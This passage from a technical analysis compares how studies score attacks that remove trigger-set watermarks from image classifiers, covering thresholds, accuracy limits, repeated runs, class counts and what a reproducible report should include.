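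A limit on accuracy loss also guards against misleading results in the owner's favour. In the ComMark paper, Yang and colleagues tested seven watermarks against six versions of model extraction on four picture collections. Only two of the 168 extracted models came within five points of the marked model's accuracy. One CIFAR-100 copy had a WSR of 76% but an accuracy of 1%, the same as guessing. A broken model that gave the owner's chosen class for most pictures of any kind could get the same scores, so this WSR is not good evidence that the copy recognises the watermark.

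### How many matches count as ownership

On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues require a WSR above 60% for perturbation queries and above 20% for the other types. The closest thresholds in the survey by Lukas and colleagues, measured on unmarked models, are 53.3% for perturbation queries, 7.2% for a white square and 15.0% for abstract pictures. The survey did not test written text, so the white square is the closest match for both content queries and patches.

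PST alone lowers the WSR of content queries to 11%, so the ownership claim fails under the 20% threshold but succeeds under the 7.2% threshold. The verdict for patch queries, which have a WSR of 9%, changes in the same way. Perturbation queries have a much higher WSR of 43%, but this is below both of their thresholds. A judge who applied the 20% threshold to every query type would accept the claim based on perturbation queries, but would probably also accept claims against many innocent models, which often answer about half of these queries correctly.

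Lukas and colleagues rescale the WSR to make schemes with different thresholds comparable. If x is the WSR and θ the scheme's threshold, their formula simplifies to

S(x) = max(0, 1 − (1 − x) / (2 · (1 − θ)))

A perfect WSR gives S = 1, and a WSR exactly at the threshold gives S = 0.5. For the two watermarks after PST, the calculation is:

- Content: 1 − 0.89 / (2 × 0.928) = 0.52, so the watermark remains.
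- Perturbation: 1 − 0.57 / (2 × 0.467) = 0.39, so the attack has removed it.

The watermark with 11 matches now scores higher than the one with 43. With Guo and colleagues' thresholds, the same formula gives 0.44 for content and 0.29 for perturbation, and both watermarks count as removed.

Rescaled values below 0.5 are hard to compare. With a threshold of 7.2%, a model that gives none of the expected answers scores 0.46. With a threshold of 53.3%, the same score means that about 50 in 100 answers match. A graph of rescaled values can therefore make a completely erased patch watermark look almost intact.

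A threshold from one study applies only roughly to another. The 7.2% threshold is below the guessing level of 10% because unmarked models usually still recognise the cat in the owner's picture. If a service distorts the picture, unmarked models may recognise the cat less often and start to guess, which would bring their WSR closer to 10% and make eleven matches unremarkable. An owner would have to measure unmarked models on distorted queries before using the 7.2% threshold against a service that distorts its inputs.

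The choice of threshold also changes the verdict on watermark augmentation. Fifteen of the 16 watermarks trained on rotated or sheared queries survived PST under Guo and colleagues' thresholds, but only four, all on CIFAR-10, survived under the 80% threshold that Lee and colleagues use for their totals.

Detection rules also differ in whether unusually few matches count as evidence. *LiBRA* (2026), a study of attacks on marks in images, describes an attack that can flip many bits of the hidden string that serves as the mark. A detector that looks only for many matching bits finds nothing in the resulting pictures, so the attack counts as a complete success. A two-sided test also flags pictures with far fewer matches than chance would produce, so under that rule the same attack is a complete failure.

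A two-sided test would be less useful for trigger queries. After PST and further training, one patch watermark on CIFAR-10 had a WSR of 1%, compared with 10% for guessing. An unmarked model that recognises the objects would also give few of the owner's false answers, so a WSR this low doesn't show that a model is a copy.

### Which of several runs counts

PST distorts pictures at random, so its effect varies from run to run. Guo and colleagues report the mean accuracy and the lowest WSR from five runs, so the two figures together do not describe any single run.

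When the lowest WSR is above the threshold, all five runs were above it, so patch queries survive the borrowed transformations no matter how the researchers combine the runs. The other four runs could still have been above the threshold when the lowest WSR is below it. Guo and colleagues write that the averages lead to the same conclusion, but they do not report the averages.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose each of the 100 trigger queries gets the expected answer with probability p, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the WSR is then

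√(p · (1 − p) / 100)

and the lowest of five runs is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The table applies this to four results on CIFAR-10.

| Query and attack | Lowest WSR of five runs | Estimated mean WSR |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, PST alone | 43% | 49% |
| Perturbation, PST with training on CIFAR-100 pictures | 47% | 53% |
| Content, PST alone | 11% | 15% |
| Content, PST with training on CIFAR-100 pictures | 6% | 9% |

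The true means are probably somewhat lower, because some queries are easier to disrupt than others, which reduces the variation between runs. All four estimates are below Guo and colleagues' thresholds, which fits their statement about averages. But under Lukas and colleagues' thresholds, the last content watermark counts as removed at 6% and retained at 9%. The estimate for perturbation queries after training is almost exactly at the 53.3% threshold.

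Lukas and colleagues instead use a game in which the owner and the thief both choose their settings. The thief's payoff is the stolen model's accuracy, or zero if the attack fails. Guo and colleagues used one setting for each watermark, so only the thief has a choice in their data.

Under Guo and colleagues' thresholds, the best input transformation on CIFAR-10 gives the thief a payoff of zero against every type of query. If the thief may also train the model further, the payoff is 89% to 91%. On CIFAR-100, the payoff for altering queries alone is 69% against perturbation queries, 68% against OOD queries and zero against the other two types. With further training, it is 73% or 74% against all four types.

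A strict limit treats a loss of 5.1 points as a complete failure. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, instead let the thief trade accuracy against the WSR:

utility = accuracy − β · WSR − cost of the attack

The number β sets how much the thief cares about the watermark. The owner has already fixed the watermark, and the thief chooses how much of the network to prune. The researchers assume that accuracy falls in a straight line as the thief prunes more and that the WSR falls exponentially. The best share to prune is then

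k* = (1/a) · ln(β · WSR₀ · a / (α + c))

where WSR₀ is the rate before the attack, a is the speed at which pruning lowers it, α is the accuracy lost per unit of pruning and c is the computing cost per unit. If the expression is negative, the thief should not prune at all.

The same trade-off can be used to rank input transformations. On CIFAR-10, blurring leaves the model with 62% accuracy and a content WSR of 6%, while PST leaves 84% and 11%. If both take the same resources to run, a thief with β above 4.4 would prefer the blur. With a verification threshold of 20%, however, the thief has no reason to choose the blur, because both attacks defeat the ownership claim and the blur leaves the service much less accurate. Utility is a smoother measure than a strict threshold, but it also counts reductions in the WSR that would make no difference in a dispute.

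### Whether the thief may also change the model

Lukas and colleagues drew their conclusion about input transformations from attacks that change nothing in the model except the order of its hidden units. The strongest results of Guo and colleagues come from PST with further training, which also changes the model. In the survey, this would count as a combination of input preprocessing and model modification, so its success does not contradict the finding that input preprocessing alone seldom works.

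Guo and colleagues say that their attack removes all watermarks, but they make this claim only about the combined version. They say that PST alone greatly lowers the WSR. Summarizing their results as "input transformation removes all watermarks" merges these two separate claims.

They also conclude that further training without PST cannot remove watermarks, but this depends on the threshold. Under the 80% rule of Lee and colleagues, training on CIFAR-100 pictures is enough to defeat patch, content and OOD queries on CIFAR-10, but not perturbation queries. The model loses three points of accuracy in each of the three successful cases.

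The two papers also differ in how much the thief knows. Guo and colleagues use the same PST settings against every type of watermark, whereas the thief in the survey knows the scheme but not its settings. The high WSRs after augmentation were measured against one fixed attack, while many of the survey's results come from a thief who can choose among attacks.

### What changes with the pictures and the number of classes

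PST lowers accuracy by only 5 or 6 percentage points on CIFAR-100, compared with 8 to 10 on CIFAR-10. A limit in percentage points also means different things on the two collections. On CIFAR-10, the content model misclassifies 6% of normal pictures before the attack and 16% under PST, more than twice as many. On CIFAR-100, its error rate rises by about a quarter, from 25% to 31%. Customers would probably notice the change on CIFAR-10 more.

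The number of classes also affects how convincing a given WSR is. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), which covers classifiers that represent each input as a very long vector, gives exact thresholds for a trigger set of 50 queries.

| Classes | Matches needed for a false-claim rate below 1% | Matches needed for a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 18 |
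| 10 | 11 | 14 |
| 26 | 7 | 8 |

Ten matches out of 50, a WSR of 20%, would meet both standards with 26 classes but neither with ten classes. The researchers checked the thresholds in 36,000 trials on each of four datasets, using unmarked models and models marked with other keys. On handwritten digits, the false-claim rate at the looser standard was 0.925%, compared with a calculated rate of 0.935%.

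On CIFAR-100, PST lowered the WSR of patch queries by 80 points to 20%, which is still twice Guo and colleagues' threshold. The remaining matches are strong evidence of ownership, because an unmarked model guessing independently among 100 classes would have less than a one in 10¹⁹ chance of matching 20 or more of 100 queries.

Their 10% threshold is strict for 100 classes. Under the same assumption of independent guessing, five matches are enough to keep the false-claim rate below 1%. After PST and further training on CIFAR-100 pictures, content queries still had a WSR of 5%, so the owner would just meet this standard. But measurements on unmarked models show that the assumption often fails, so a careful owner would require more than five matches.

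In the relighting study, PST did so much damage to ImageNet models that a five-point limit would exclude it, whatever happened to the watermark.

### Which verdicts are stable

The next table applies different rules to PST. "Yes" means the attack counts as a success for the thief. Thresholds are listed in the order perturbation, patch, content and OOD. The rows with further training use pictures from the model's original collection.

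| Attack | Thresholds | Limit on accuracy loss | Perturbation | Patch | Content | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PST alone, CIFAR-10 | 60, 20, 20, 20% | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PST alone, CIFAR-10 | 53, 7, 7, 15% | None | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| PST alone, CIFAR-10 | 20% for all | None | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PST alone, CIFAR-10 | 80% for all | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PST alone, CIFAR-10 | Any of these | 5 points | No | No | No | No |
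| PST with further training, CIFAR-10 | 60, 20, 20, 20% | 5 points | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PST with further training, CIFAR-10 | 53, 7, 7, 15% | 5 points | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PST with further training, CIFAR-10 | 20% for all | 5 points | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PST alone, CIFAR-100 | 60, 10, 10, 10% | None | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| PST alone, CIFAR-100 | 60, 10, 10, 10% | 5 points | Yes | No | No | Yes |
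| PST with further training, CIFAR-100 | 60, 10, 10, 10% | 5 points | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdict changes least for OOD queries. PST lowers their WSR to 8% or less in every version, and the attack fails only where it lowers accuracy too much. For perturbation queries, the only other "No" comes from the 20% threshold, which is too low for that type.

The verdicts on patch and content queries depend much more on the rules. Under PST alone, they change with the threshold, the accuracy limit and the number of classes. With further training, patches have a WSR of 1% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on CIFAR-100, which makes the case against them fairly secure. Content queries have a WSR of 5% on both datasets, close enough to the lowest thresholds that an average over five runs might reverse the result.

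The two studies are therefore compatible. On small pictures, a thief who can warp every query and retrain the model can defeat all four types of watermark with little loss of accuracy. A thief who only blurs, compresses or adds noise usually has to accept a large loss of accuracy or leave the watermark readable. The survey did not test warping, so its results don't show how PST alone would perform under the survey's rules.

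### What others need in order to re-score a test

Guo and colleagues' results could be re-scored because they printed an accuracy next to every WSR. Their augmentation results are less useful in this respect. They give each augmented model's accuracy under PST but not its accuracy before the attack, so nobody can calculate the loss. A report that others can re-score needs at least the following:

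- The accuracy and the WSR from each run, as a pair, along with both figures before the attack. Means and minimums can then be calculated by anyone who needs them.
- The number of trigger queries and the way the owner chose the expected answers, since 20% of 50 queries is weaker evidence than 20% of 1,000.
- The score of each unmarked model, on the original queries and on the transformed ones. An average alone hides the innocent model that comes closest to a false claim.
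- The statistical test and the false-claim rate behind the threshold. *LiBRA* recommends stating the tested quantity, the assumption about unmarked cases and the significance level.
- Results for thresholds near the chosen one. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), on networks that process graphs such as molecules, fixes a threshold of 94 before the attacks and gives the rates of false claims and missed copies for every threshold from 92 to 96.
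- The strength of each transformation in stated units, at several levels from barely visible to ruinous. "Blur" or "rotation" without a number is not enough to repeat the test.
- The thief's resources, including the model file, the number and source of the pictures, any labels, and knowledge of the watermarking method.
- Separate results for transformations that the owner used in training and for ones that the model had never seen.
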